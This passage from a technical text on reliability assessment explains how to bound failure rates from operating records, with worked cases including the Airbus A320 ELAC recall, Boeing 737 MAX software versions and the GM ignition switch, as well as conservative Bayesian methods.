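The old bound was 0.1%, and the largest ratio is 100, so the new bound is 10%. The wrong limit would cause exactly that failure rate, so the rescaled bound would have been an accurate warning. If the log shows that no demand involved the solvent, the assessor has to assume that every solvent demand could fail. She then adds the solvent's whole 10% share to the bound for the other liquids.

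The table also shows that only the solvent needs more evidence. The record contains about 1,650 clean demands with water-based liquids and 1,347 with oils, which is enough for the new mix. To bring the bound back to 0.1%, the manufacturer needs about 300 clean demands with the solvent, rather than another 3,000 across all the liquids. It can run these on a rig if the testers know the solvent's true limit.

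Rescaling would also have given a useful warning in Ladkin's sensor case. Suppose the old plants spent five hours a year in extreme conditions and the new plant spends three hours a day. Extreme hours are then about 220 times as common, and the bound rises from 6 failures per million hours to about 1,300, or roughly one a month, which is far too high for SIL 1. The sensor actually failed about twice as often as that bound, because its chips had changed and the new plant did not restart it after each extreme period. A ratio of hours doesn't account for either difference.

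Ladkin and Littlewood cite Peter Bishop's 2002 paper *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*. Bishop's method sorts use by section of the program's code instead of by type of input, and adjusts the reliability bound according to how much more often each section will run in the new use. A developer can measure this by running the program on inputs from both the old and new uses.

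Sorting by executed code is more objective than sorting by an assessor's categories, but it would not have helped with Ariane 5. The conversion that failed had also run on Ariane 4 flights, so a count of executed code would have shown it as thoroughly exercised, even though the number it had to convert was now a different size. The Inquiry Board recommended a check that fits this fault better, which was to identify every assumption the flight software makes about the values it receives and compare each one with the restrictions on the equipment's use.

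## Checking which version the record belongs to and what it missed

The sensors in Ladkin's example had newer chips than the ones that had built up the operating record, so the record belonged to a slightly different product. Manufacturers routinely update software, replace parts that suppliers have discontinued and correct faults, often without changing the product's name. An assessor therefore has to find out how much of the record comes from the version she is judging. She also has to ask how many failures people overlooked or blamed on something else.

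### Forty million hours, of which 200,000 count

Suppose an aircraft type has flown 40 million hours without a certain failure. The 3/T rule gives an upper bound of 7.5 failures per 100 million hours. But the maker has updated the flight control software several times, and the type has flown only 200,000 of those hours with the current version. If the latest update could have introduced the failure, only those 200,000 hours count. The bound is then 1.5 failures per 100,000 hours, which is 200 times higher.

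A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly ten hours a day logs 200,000 hours in 20 days and 40 million in 11 years. If the maker releases a new version every six months, no version logs much more than 1.8 million hours. Each version's record can then support a bound no better than about 1.6 failures per million hours, however long the type stays in service. The record of an AI model that its developer replaces every few months is limited in the same way.

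### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the NTSB's preliminary report, which the blog post *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026) reproduces. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators BEA, adds that the dive lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The dive probably began while one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) was taking over from the other. These computers move the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

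JetBlue's first response suited a random hardware failure. According to the airline's report to the FAA, its technical staff traced the problem to the second ELAC, and mechanics replaced the unit, tested the system and cleared it for service. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes that report and the alert that Airbus sent to airlines four weeks later. Airbus had found that the ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevator on the tail could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

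On the same day, 28 November, the European aviation regulator EASA issued *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025), which required airlines to replace or modify every affected computer before the aircraft's next flight. The FAA issued a matching order. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, of which fewer than 100 still needed work when the article appeared. *«Σταματήστε αμέσως τις πτήσεις»*, from the Greek news site SDNA, reported that the 6,000 were more than half of the A320 family in service and that about two thirds of them needed only a return to earlier software.

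Solar radiation that corrupts a computer's memory affects one computer at a time, like the stray photons in Morgan's example. Whether the software copes with corrupted data depends on its design, which every copy shares. If Airbus is right about L104, the many flights on earlier software provided no evidence about its weakness in handling corrupted data. Returning to the earlier version, L103+, quickly made the older record relevant again.

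Investigators have not confirmed the link. The NTSB's preliminary report, from January 2026, mentions a concern with the software's design as a possible contributing factor and says the investigation is ongoing. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, still uses the phrase "possible contributing factor". SCSC (2026), an article in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's May newsletter, acknowledges that engineers can only guess at the cause. It suggests that L104 introduced a new function that the other channels did not cross-check, and describes it as surprising that the upset came so soon after the update's release. *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), a message to the safety engineers' mailing list, describes it as a puzzle that the makers "got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong".

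Identifying the affected aircraft also took some time. Airbus issued three versions of its alert in two days, and EASA later explained that the revisions clarified which configurations were affected. EASA's first order defined the affected computer as one with L104. The July order lists two part numbers, because L104 exists in two forms, only one of which airlines can load as data. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 US aircraft, of which the agency estimated that about 550 might need the change.

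If exactly those 550 aircraft were running L104, an assessor who credited it with the whole US fleet's daily hours would overstate its exposure by a factor of 3.6. She would also need the date each aircraft received the software, because earlier flights used another version.

### The Boeing 737 MAX's flight management software

Airlines that fly the Boeing 737 MAX have had to choose between an old and a new version of its flight management software, which plans the route and guides the autopilot along it. Asianet Newsable's *Boeing 737 MAX Software Glitch Does Not Pose In-Flight Safety Issue* explains that in the newest version, U14, part of the automatic guidance can drop out if the pilots abandon a landing and then change their planned path. The pilots may then have to fly manually without some autopilot functions. This is a different problem from the one behind the crashes of 2018 and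 2019.

The fault first appeared at the Canadian airline WestJet in November 2024, according to *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026). WestJet told Boeing, but Boeing reportedly did not tell its other customers for nearly two years. This is less certain because UA.News' *FAA may certify Boeing 737 MAX 10 despite software glitch* takes it from the trade site Simple Flying. If it is true, an airline that checked U14's known problems in 2025 would not have found this one.

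US airlines had other reasons to avoid U14. Ostrower reports that they knew of many glitches in it and stayed for years with a version that is nearly a decade old. Southwest, United, American and Alaska said they were not flying aircraft with the faulty version. Boeing has returned new aircraft to older software so that it can keep delivering them, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing*. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 can run either version, but the MAX 7 and MAX 10 currently use only U14.

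The problem therefore delayed approval of the MAX 10, as Walsh (2026) reported on 30 September in *FAA Delays 737 MAX 10 Certification Over Software Issue*. The FAA was investigating by late September 2026. On 2 October an FAA review board decided the fault was not a safety risk, because pilots keep full control and the cockpit indications are "clear and unambiguous". Some industry officials had worried that the extra work could overload a crew at low altitude in bad weather. The FAA chose to issue a non-mandatory bulletin and said it would consider further action if it received new information.

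The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October (Centre for Aviation, *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10*, 2026). The fault is still there, and UA.News, citing Simple Flying, reports that it could be corrected in 2028 at the earliest.

The test programme for the MAX 10 included a little over 2,000 flight hours, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. Even if a failure never occurred in those hours, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.5 per thousand hours. Nearly all the operating evidence about rare failures must therefore come from other 737 models. For the flight management software, that means aircraft already flying with U14. The big US airlines' caution about U14 protected their passengers from its faults, but their fleets therefore added no hours to its record.

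### What a change leaves intact

Some of an old record can still apply to a new version. If the maker of the relief valves updates the controller's software, the rubber seals are the same, so the evidence about them carries over in full. The evidence about the stored temperature limits also carries over if engineers can show that the update changed neither the limits nor the code that reads them. For a simple controller, they can do this by comparing the two versions line by line. This is much harder for a large program, whose parts share memory and processor time, so a change to one part can disturb another.

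When nobody can rule out such an effect, makers often argue that because they made the update to correct faults, the new version should be more reliable than the old version's record suggests.

### Diminishing returns from correcting faults

Littlewood and Strigini studied the log of a program whose developers corrected a fault after every failure. They used a reliability growth model to estimate the average time to the next failure at several points in the log.

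| Failures so far | Total running time (seconds) | Estimated mean time to next failure (seconds) | Running time divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288 | 22 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 | 42 |
| 120 | 56,485 | 896 | 63 |

Between the 40th failure and the 120th, the total running time grew almost ninefold, but the mean time to the next failure only tripled. If the trend continued, reaching a mean of a million hours between failures would take far more than 63 million hours of running and correcting the program.

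Reliability growth slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (Adams, 1984) estimated how often each known fault in several large IBM products caused a failure. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure on a single machine only about once in 5,000 years. IBM knew about them only because so many customers ran the software.

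Suppose a program has 1,000 such faults and no others. It fails about once in five years. Correcting ten of the faults lowers the failure rate by 1%. If one of the corrections also adds a fault that causes a failure once a year, the program fails about six times as often as before. A long list of corrected faults is therefore weak evidence that the new version is much more reliable, unless the list includes the faults that caused most of the failures.

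### A worst case from the number of faults

*A Conservative Theory for Long-Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) gives an upper limit on a program's failure rate after a period of use and correction. The limit depends only on the number of faults at the start, N, and the running time, T.

1. Fault i causes failures at a constant rate λᵢ until its first failure, when the developers remove it.
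2. The chance that the fault has caused no failure by time T, and so is still there, is exp(−λᵢT).
3. Its expected contribution to the failure rate at time T is therefore λᵢ·exp(−λᵢT). This is small for a fault with a high rate, which is almost certainly gone, and also for one with a very low rate, which hardly ever causes a failure.
4. The derivative with respect to λᵢ is (1 − λᵢT)·exp(−λᵢT), which is zero when λᵢ = 1/T. The contribution is largest at that rate, where it equals 1/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718.
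5. All N faults together contribute at most N/(eT).

If a program starts with 20 faults and runs for 40 million hours, its expected failure rate is at most 1.8 per 10 million hours. This figure is an average over all the ways the debugging could have gone, so a particular program may do worse. It can be forecast before the program runs, whereas the 3/T rule is calculated from a failure-free record.

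Nobody knows N exactly, so developers usually estimate it from the length of the program and the number of faults per thousand lines in similar programs. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the limit is wrong by the same factor.

The derivation also assumes that the pattern of use stays the same, that the developers notice every failure and remove its cause, and that they never add a fault, though updates often do. Suppose the latest update added two faults, and the fleet has since run for 200,000 hours. These two faults are then expected to contribute at most 3.7 failures per million hours, which is 20 times the limit for the 20 original faults.

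### Arguments that a replacement is no worse

Some makers claim only that a new version is no worse than the old one, but an assessor still has to decide how sure she is of that.

Suppose she has 40 million clean hours on the old version, so she is 95% sure its failure rate is below 7.5 per 100 million hours, and she is 90% sure that the new version is no worse. Her two doubts add up to at most 15%, so she can be at least 85% sure that the new version's rate is below the same figure. If the old version had flown ten times as many clean hours, the figure would be ten times lower, but her 10% doubt about the change would remain. She can reduce that doubt only with evidence about the change, for example by running both versions on the same inputs and examining every difference in their outputs.

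Salako and Zhao summarise research on such arguments, both for a system that replaces an older one in the same use and for a system that moves to a new use. One of the studies applies the idea to self-driving cars. The research uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the few beliefs she can justify and the calculation finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

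Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…*, show that an assessor can be too optimistic about a new version even if she is certain that it is at least as good as the old one. This can happen when she takes her beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one and then updates them on the new version's clean tests. The method looks pessimistic because the prior gives the new version no credit for any improvement.

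Suppose a safety function is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. The assessor believes there is a 90% chance that the old version never fails and a 10% chance that it fails on one demand in 100. The new version then completes 300 test demands without a failure. A version that fails on one demand in 100 has only about a 5% chance of passing all 300. If she applies her beliefs about the old version to the new one, the chance that the new version misses the requirement falls from 10% to about 0.5%.

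But suppose the developers did improve the bad case, so that if the old version failed on one demand in 100, the new one fails on one in 1,000. In that case the new version still misses the requirement, but it has a 74% chance of passing the test. After 300 clean demands, the chance that it misses the requirement is 7.6%. The test provides much less reassurance, even though the new version is certainly no worse than the old one, because a moderate failure rate is harder to detect than a high one.

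### Failures that nobody recognises

Even an assessor who knows the version of every unit will get the wrong bound if the failure count is incomplete. Suppose people recognise and record only a share d of the failures, and each failure has the same chance of being among them. Recorded failures then occur at a rate of dλ, so the 3/T rule applies to dλ, and the upper bound on λ itself is

3/(dT).

With 40 million hours and no recorded failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 7.5 per 100 million hours if people recognise every failure, 75 if they recognise a tenth and 750 if they recognise a hundredth. This correction for missed failures is multiplied by the correction for software versions. With 200,000 hours on the current software and half of all failures recorded, the bound is 3 per 100,000 hours.

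Bishop and Bloomfield's limit changes in the same way. Developers remove a fault only after they recognise one of its failures, so the chance that the fault remains at time T is exp(−dλT), and the limit becomes N/(edT).

A failure may be missing from a record because the crew didn't notice it, because they didn't report it, or because the report stayed with the maker, as WestJet's reportedly did. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, passengers suing over the October 2025 flight allege that JetBlue already knew of an autopilot glitch that recurred across its fleet when one ELAC took over from another. If the allegation is true, the flight was one of a series, and a record that listed only injuries would have left out the earlier cases.

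### The General Motors ignition switch

A failure can also be recorded under the wrong cause. In the early 2000s General Motors (GM) began fitting a faulty ignition switch to small cars such as the Saturn Ion and the Chevrolet Cobalt. The switch turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position while driving. The engine then stopped, the steering and brakes lost their power assistance, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

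*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch Recalls* (2014), which GM's board commissioned from the lawyer Anton Valukas, describes how the evidence ended up in separate places. Drivers complained that their cars stalled, and GM's engineers classed this as a customer convenience issue. In 2005 the company told dealers to advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings. Other GM staff examined crashes in which the airbags had not inflated, but for years they did not connect them with the switch, partly because they did not understand that its position could disable the airbags. A Wisconsin state trooper made the connection in a 2007 crash report, and GM had a copy in its files.

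In 2006 a GM engineer approved a switch that was harder to turn but kept the old part number, which made the cause of the airbag failures more difficult to find. Investigators later noticed that the failures seemed to stop with cars from the 2008 model year, but GM's records showed no change to the switch. In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took apart switches from different years and found the difference. GM began the recall in February 2014 and extended it to about 2.6 million cars.

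That spring GM linked 13 deaths to the switch. A GM-funded compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. The fund's standard of proof was looser than an engineer's would be, so the two counts are not strictly comparable. Taken at face value, they suggest that GM had recognised only about a tenth of the deaths even when it knew what to look for. For most of the preceding decade it had attributed hardly any to the switch. When d is close to zero, 3/(dT) is too large to be a useful bound at any realistic mileage.

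An assessor who had asked GM in 2010 for a list of crashes caused by the ignition switch would probably have received a very short one. She would have learned more by asking for all crashes in which the airbags did not inflate, whatever the supposed cause, and comparing their rate by model year, because such an effect is much easier to count correctly than a cause.

### Estimating the share of failures recognised

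An assessor can sometimes estimate d by comparing two sources that record the same kind of event. Suppose that in one year an airline's crews report 60 unexpected pitch changes, and a program that scans flight-data recordings finds 80. If 24 events appear in both lists, the crews reported 24 of the program's 80 events, so their d is about 30%. The program found 24 of the crews' 60, so its d is about 40%. The true total is therefore about 80/0.4, or 200. The two lists together contain 116 different events, or 58% of that total.

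Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. It requires that a fish from the first catch be no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. Failure reports often don't meet this condition, because a dramatic event is more likely to appear in both lists and a subtle one in neither. For example, a crash that the police blame on speeding will probably be recorded as speeding in the carmaker's files too. This dependence between the lists makes the overlap too large and the estimate of d too high.

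An operator can also test the reporting system directly. It might feed 100 simulated faults into a plant's monitoring system and count how many reach the central log with the right description. If 70 do, d is about 70% for faults of that kind. The test doesn't measure d for faults that the testers did not think to simulate, and an undiscovered design fault is likely to be one of those.

Both methods usually measure d for minor events, since a clean record has no serious ones to count. Serious failures are generally more likely to be noticed and reported, so an estimate from minor events is often conservative. The ignition switch is an exception. GM knew about many of the fatal crashes, but the drivers who died could not report that the engine had stopped first.

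## Combining the record with other evidence

Even if an assessor knows that every hour in a record comes from the right version, that future use will match past use and that operators noticed every failure, the record will usually still be too short for the strictest targets. Part of the support must come from other evidence, such as an analysis of the design. The assessor needs a way to add that evidence without making the conclusion depend entirely on a hopeful guess about the design.

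### How little 1,000 hours can add

Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that has run for 1,000 hours in testing without a failure, and a claim that its median time to failure is a million hours. An assessor who starts from ignorance gets a median of 1,000 hours, the length of the test. To reach a million, she has to start with the beliefs of someone who has already seen 999,000 hours without a failure. The tests then raise her median from 999,000 hours to a million, an increase of 0.1%, so her support for the claim depends almost entirely on what she believed before testing.

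A strong prior is acceptable, but the claim is then only as good as the grounds for that prior. A reviewer should spend most of their time on those grounds and very little on the 1,000 operating hours.

### Grounds for a strong prior

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of the code and the quality of the development work as the usual grounds for confidence in software. The earlier cases show how each can fail.

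A simple program helps because people can check it thoroughly. A competent reviewer could confirm in an afternoon that the valve's controller compares temperatures correctly, but would miss the wrong temperature limit unless they also looked up the solvent's properties.

Formal proof goes further by showing mathematically that a program meets its specification on every possible input, including untested ones. But if the specification wrongly gives 170 °C for the solvent, a proof will confirm that the controller keeps the valve shut at 160 °C. The software that checks the proof may also have faults.

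Engineers can also analyse a design by working through what might go wrong and what would follow. This finds only the causes they think of, so it can miss causes like the GPS signal or Ariane 5's trajectory.

Similar products add only one observation per design, and the designs may all share a mistake. Good development practice is the weakest basis for a numerical estimate, and IEC 61508 does not derive one from it.

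Regulators differ on how to use such evidence. Western civil aviation regulators ask developers to show good practice but do not require a probabilistic argument about design faults, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). Britain's nuclear regulator asks for two separate lines of argument, one based on the quality of production and the other on independent checks that include statistical testing. Bishop and his co-authors find the British approach more realistic, but they note that nuclear regulators usually apply it to systems whose individual targets are modest because a power station has several layers of protection.

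### A simple backup that may have no faults

Simplicity is most useful in a system with two different channels. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, by Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby, analyses a system in which a complex channel A does the normal work and a simple channel B only has to bring the system to a safe state if A fails. The method therefore suits a reactor, which operators can shut down, better than an aircraft in flight. The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains the argument.

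1. Let p_A be the chance that A fails dangerously on a random demand, and p_B the chance that B has any fault at all.
2. If B has no faults, it never fails, so the system can fail only when A fails and B is faulty.
3. B is either faulty or not before any demand arrives. Which demand comes next makes no difference to that, so the two chances multiply, and the system's failure probability is at most p_A × p_B.

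Eckhardt and Lee's result rules out this multiplication for two ordinary programs, because both tend to fail on the same hard inputs. The multiplication is valid here because whether a program is free of faults does not depend on the input.

An assessor has only estimates of p_A and p_B, and one mistake could make both estimates wrong. If the same engineer gave both channels the limit of 170 °C, both would fail on the solvent. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C that a common cause defeats both channels, which gives

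C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates if there is no common cause. With C at 1 in 100,000 and both estimates at 1 in 1,000, the result is 1.1 in 100,000. The common cause accounts for about 90% of it, so further work on either channel would hardly help.

The chapter takes its value of C from the British nuclear industry's limit on how low a common-cause probability anyone may claim. It quotes this limit per operating hour but uses it per demand, so the total is only an illustration. The estimate of 1 in 1,000 for B is also a judgement, which has to allow for faulty proof tools and a wrong or incomplete specification.

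### Stating only what the assessor can justify

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify all of those from a design review. Assessors often choose a convenient mathematical curve instead, and that choice may then determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by requiring much less information. In its simplest form, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure probability per demand is at or below some low value ε. She wants to know how confident she can be, after n demands without a failure, that this probability is below the requirement, a higher value b.

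The method looks for the least favourable prior that agrees with her statement.

1. A clean record multiplies the weight of each failure probability p by (1 − p)ⁿ, so it penalises high values more than low ones.
2. The weight θ can lie anywhere from 0 to ε. The worst place is ε itself, because a clean record takes the most weight away there.
3. The remaining 1 − θ can lie anywhere above ε. Weight between ε and b would support the claim, so the worst prior puts none there. Of the values that violate the requirement, those just above b lose the least weight.

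The confidence that the requirement holds is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

No prior that agrees with the assessor's statement can give a lower figure. If θ is zero, the guaranteed confidence stays at zero however many demands pass without a failure, so the method can't help someone who has no opinion about the design.

Salako and Zhao give an example in which the assessor is 75% confident that a safety function fails on at most one demand in 100,000 (ε). The requirement is one in 10,000 (b), the weakest that counts as SIL 4. After 10,000 demands without a failure, the weight on ε falls from 0.75 to 0.679, and the weight on b falls from 0.25 to 0.092. The guaranteed confidence that the function meets the requirement is then 0.679/(0.679 + 0.092), or about 0.88. After 30,000 demands without a failure, it is about 0.98.

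The number of demands needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on θ.

| Initial confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Clean demands needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The 3/T rule requires 30,000 failure-free demands for the same target, about as many as an assessor with slightly more than 50% initial confidence would need. She needs fewer than the rule requires only if her initial confidence is higher than that.

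The same formula applies to driverless cars. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's 2022 paper gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident, before any driving, that a fleet's death rate is a hundred times below that of human drivers. To be 95% confident that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, she needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the 3/T rule. But it is hard to imagine what would justify 90% confidence in a rate of about one death per 10 billion miles. They present the figure as confirmation of how difficult the goal is. Driverless cars also depend on machine learning, which rules out many established methods of checking a program against its requirements.

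### When clean runs may come in long stretches

All these figures assume that demands are independent. The design effect corrects for groups of similar demands, but it needs a value for the correlation. Salako and Zhao let the assessor say how likely any dependence is. They use Klotz's 1973 two-parameter model, as in their calculation for runs of failures.

1. Each run has an overall chance x of failing.
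2. A run that follows a failure has a chance λ of failing too.
3. A run that follows a success has a chance q of failing. The overall rate stays at x only if x = λx + q(1 − x), so q = (1 − λ)x / (1 − x).
4. The chance that n runs are all clean is the chance that the first succeeds and that every later one succeeds after a success, which is (1 − x)(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ = x, the runs are independent and the chance of a clean record over n runs is (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is higher, each run is more likely to repeat the result of the one before. At λ = 1, every run repeats the first result, so the chance of a clean record is 1 − x, however long the record.

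Suppose the assessor now gives a probability φ to bunching of some kind. The worst prior puts all of φ on systems that just miss the requirement and have λ = 1, because a clean record counts hardly at all against them. The guaranteed confidence becomes

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ + φ(1 − b)].

The opposite doubt, that a failure makes the next run more likely to succeed, has almost no effect on a clean record. The table uses the numbers from the example and adds a doubt φ of 5%. In the last column, the assessor is 75% confident that the software has no faults, so ε = 0.

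| Clean demands | No doubt about independence | 5% doubt | 5% doubt, possibly fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 30,000 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 100,000 | above 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 300,000 | above 0.999 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 500,000 | above 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With a 5% doubt, confidence peaks at about 0.90 after some 35,000 clean demands and then falls. The early successes are mostly evidence against the ordinary bad system, which fails independently on one demand in 10,000 and would probably have failed by then. Once that system is ruled out, the good system and the stuck one remain. The good system, which fails independently on one demand in 100,000, has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 demands without a failure, while the stuck system is almost certain to complete them. Each further success therefore makes the stuck system more probable.

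A fault-free system is certain to have a clean record, so a clean record never counts against it. Confidence rises towards a ceiling very close to θ/(θ + φ), where the record can no longer distinguish a perfect system from a stuck one. Salako and Zhao use θ = 0.7 for a simple reactor protection system, and with φ = 0.05 the ceiling is about 0.93.

### Whether falling confidence makes sense

An assessor is less confident after half a million successes than she was after 30,000, which seems absurd. Some of the effect is reasonable, and some comes from how the method treats her prior.

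The ceiling is reasonable because Salako and Zhao's perfectly stuck system represents ordinary problems, such as test cases that are all easy or a checking procedure that misses wrong answers. Testers who check the valve's controller against the designer's own list will record a success every time the valve stays shut at 160 °C. A million more tests of that kind would not reveal the problem, so an assessor who started with a 5% chance that the problem exists would have no reason to lower it.

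The steep fall comes mainly from the worst-case prior, which puts all the favourable weight exactly at one failure in 100,000. Few people who believe that a failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000 would rule out a lower one. If half of the 75% went to one failure in 10 million, confidence after 300,000 clean demands would be 0.88 rather than 0.43. Confidence would still fall eventually, but only after millions of demands.

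Salako and Zhao also tried smooth priors with weight on very low failure probabilities. When they allowed a 5% doubt, confidence still peaked and then tended to zero, though it stayed high for longer when the assessor was more confident at the start. They point out that strongly correlated results undermine classical confidence bounds too, so the difficulty is not specific to their method.

The figure is a guaranteed minimum, so a fall in it does not prove that the system is less likely to be safe. But the assessor should not quote the peak figure and ignore later operation. The assessor should first find out why the record shows no failures.

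The assessor can lower φ with evidence about the tests themselves. If testers plant known faults in a copy of the software and the tests catch them, the checking procedure works at least for faults of that kind. Lowering φ to 0.5% raises the ceiling on confidence in a possibly fault-free system from 0.94 to 0.993. According to Salako and Zhao, a few real failures can have a similar effect, since a stuck system would have shown either no failures or only failures. Confidence can then grow towards certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of failure-free demands needed.

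Very small doubts matter when the claim is strict. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system that cannot be fault-free passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are assumed to be independent, an assessor can be 99% sure that the system's failure probability is at most 0.0047%. A doubt of 0.35% about independence raises that bound to 10%. An assessor who wants to be 99% sure can have at most 1% of doubt in total, and an unresolved worry about the tests can account for all of it.

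Evidence from a different context can also raise confidence only up to a limit. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle with 200 clean scenarios in new conditions. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises the guaranteed confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899, where it levels off. The limit depends on the assessor's prior beliefs, including how sure she is that the new conditions are no worse than the old.

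### The chance that the next stretch is clean

Operators often care more about whether the system will run for the next year without failure than about a bound on its failure probability. Salako and Muhammad derive the lowest probability of no failures in the next m demands that is consistent with an assessor's partial beliefs. They extend earlier results to any number of stated beliefs and to records that contain failures.

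In the simplest case, an assessor has confidence θ that the system has no faults, and has no view on how unreliable it is if it does have faults. Suppose the system has completed n demands without failure and has to complete another n.

1. Let u be the chance that a faulty system survives n demands. Its chance of surviving 2n is u².
2. After the clean record, the chance of surviving the next n demands is [θ + (1 − θ)u²] / [θ + (1 − θ)u].
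3. This is lowest at u = √θ / (1 + √θ), where it equals 2√θ / (1 + √θ).

With θ = 0.9, the assessor can be at least 97% sure that the system will survive the next stretch, and with θ = 0.5, at least 83% sure. An assessor with no prior knowledge who uses t₀/(t + t₀) gets 50%. The worst case is a faulty system that had about an even chance of surviving so far, because a much less reliable one would probably have failed already and a much more reliable one would probably survive the next stretch too.

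Salako and Muhammad also measure how much the evidence required can depend on a convenient choice of prior. If all failure probabilities are equally plausible, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough for a 99% chance of getting through the next 46 without failure. They then keep only the weight that this prior gives to failure probabilities below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior with the same three weights needs 46,861 failure-free demands. The difference of about 42,000 comes from the first prior's assumptions about how the weight is spread within each range.

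Failures make the choice of prior even more important. With one failure in the record, the total number of demands required is 9,229 under the smooth prior and 52,320 under the worst-case prior. Salako and Muhammad credit Littlewood and Wright with showing that, after a correction, it is more cautious to keep the whole record and assume the correction changed nothing than to restart the count. Even if the failure came on the last of the 4,602 demands, a restarted test would end after 9,204, slightly sooner than the 9,229 required if the failure stays in the record.

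If an assessor states too little about her beliefs before the tests, one failure can reduce the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, however many successes surround it. For example, if she states only that the system may be perfect, a failure disproves this, and nothing else she has stated limits how bad the system could be. Salako and Muhammad argue that this result is not too conservative, because her stated beliefs do not rule out a very bad system. She can avoid it by also stating, before the tests, how likely the system is to be very reliable but not perfect, if she has evidence for that.

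### Doubt about a newly approved design

The prior for a new product usually comes from its approval process. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which that process went badly wrong, and argue that risk figures should include the possibility that approval has failed.

Strigini (2025) illustrated the effect in slides for a workshop. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident per 10 million flights, but 10% are much worse and have one per 100. A passenger on a new model then accepts a risk of

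0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻²,

or about one in 1,000. The bad models account for almost all of it, so proving that the good ones are ten times safer would make no visible difference.

Clean flights reduce the estimated risk. A model that crashes once per 100 flights would almost certainly have crashed within 1,000 flights, so after 1,000 clean flights the risk on the next one is down to about 1.5 in 10 million. This result depends on the bad models crashing that often. If the assessor knows only that 10% of models are worse, by an unknown amount, the worst case after n clean flights is that the bad models crash about once every n flights. The extra risk per flight is then at most about 0.04/n, which is 4 in 100,000 after 1,000 clean flights. Reducing it to one in 10 million takes nearly 400,000 clean flights.

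### Letting early operation justify wider operation

Operators commonly start with a few units, see how they perform and then add more. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) formalise this practice mathematically and call it confidence bootstrapping. The operator sets an acceptable probability of a mishap. The record and the prior then determine the confidence horizon, which is how much further the fleet can run before the risk exceeds that limit. Each period without a mishap extends the horizon.

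The formula for the next stretch of operation shows how this works. The table assumes an assessor who is 90% confident that a design cannot cause the mishap.

| Length of the next stage, compared with the clean record | Highest possible risk of a mishap in that stage |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.4% |
| The same | 2.6% |
| Three times | 4.9% |
| Ten times | 7.3% |
| Unlimited | 10% |

Suppose 100 driverless vehicles have run for a year without an accident, and the operator accepts a 5% risk. The next stage can be three times as long as the record, or 300 vehicle-years. A fleet of 100 would take three years to complete that stage, but a fleet of 600 would take six months. A growing fleet therefore finishes the stage sooner, and the operator can control the risk by choosing how fast the fleet grows.

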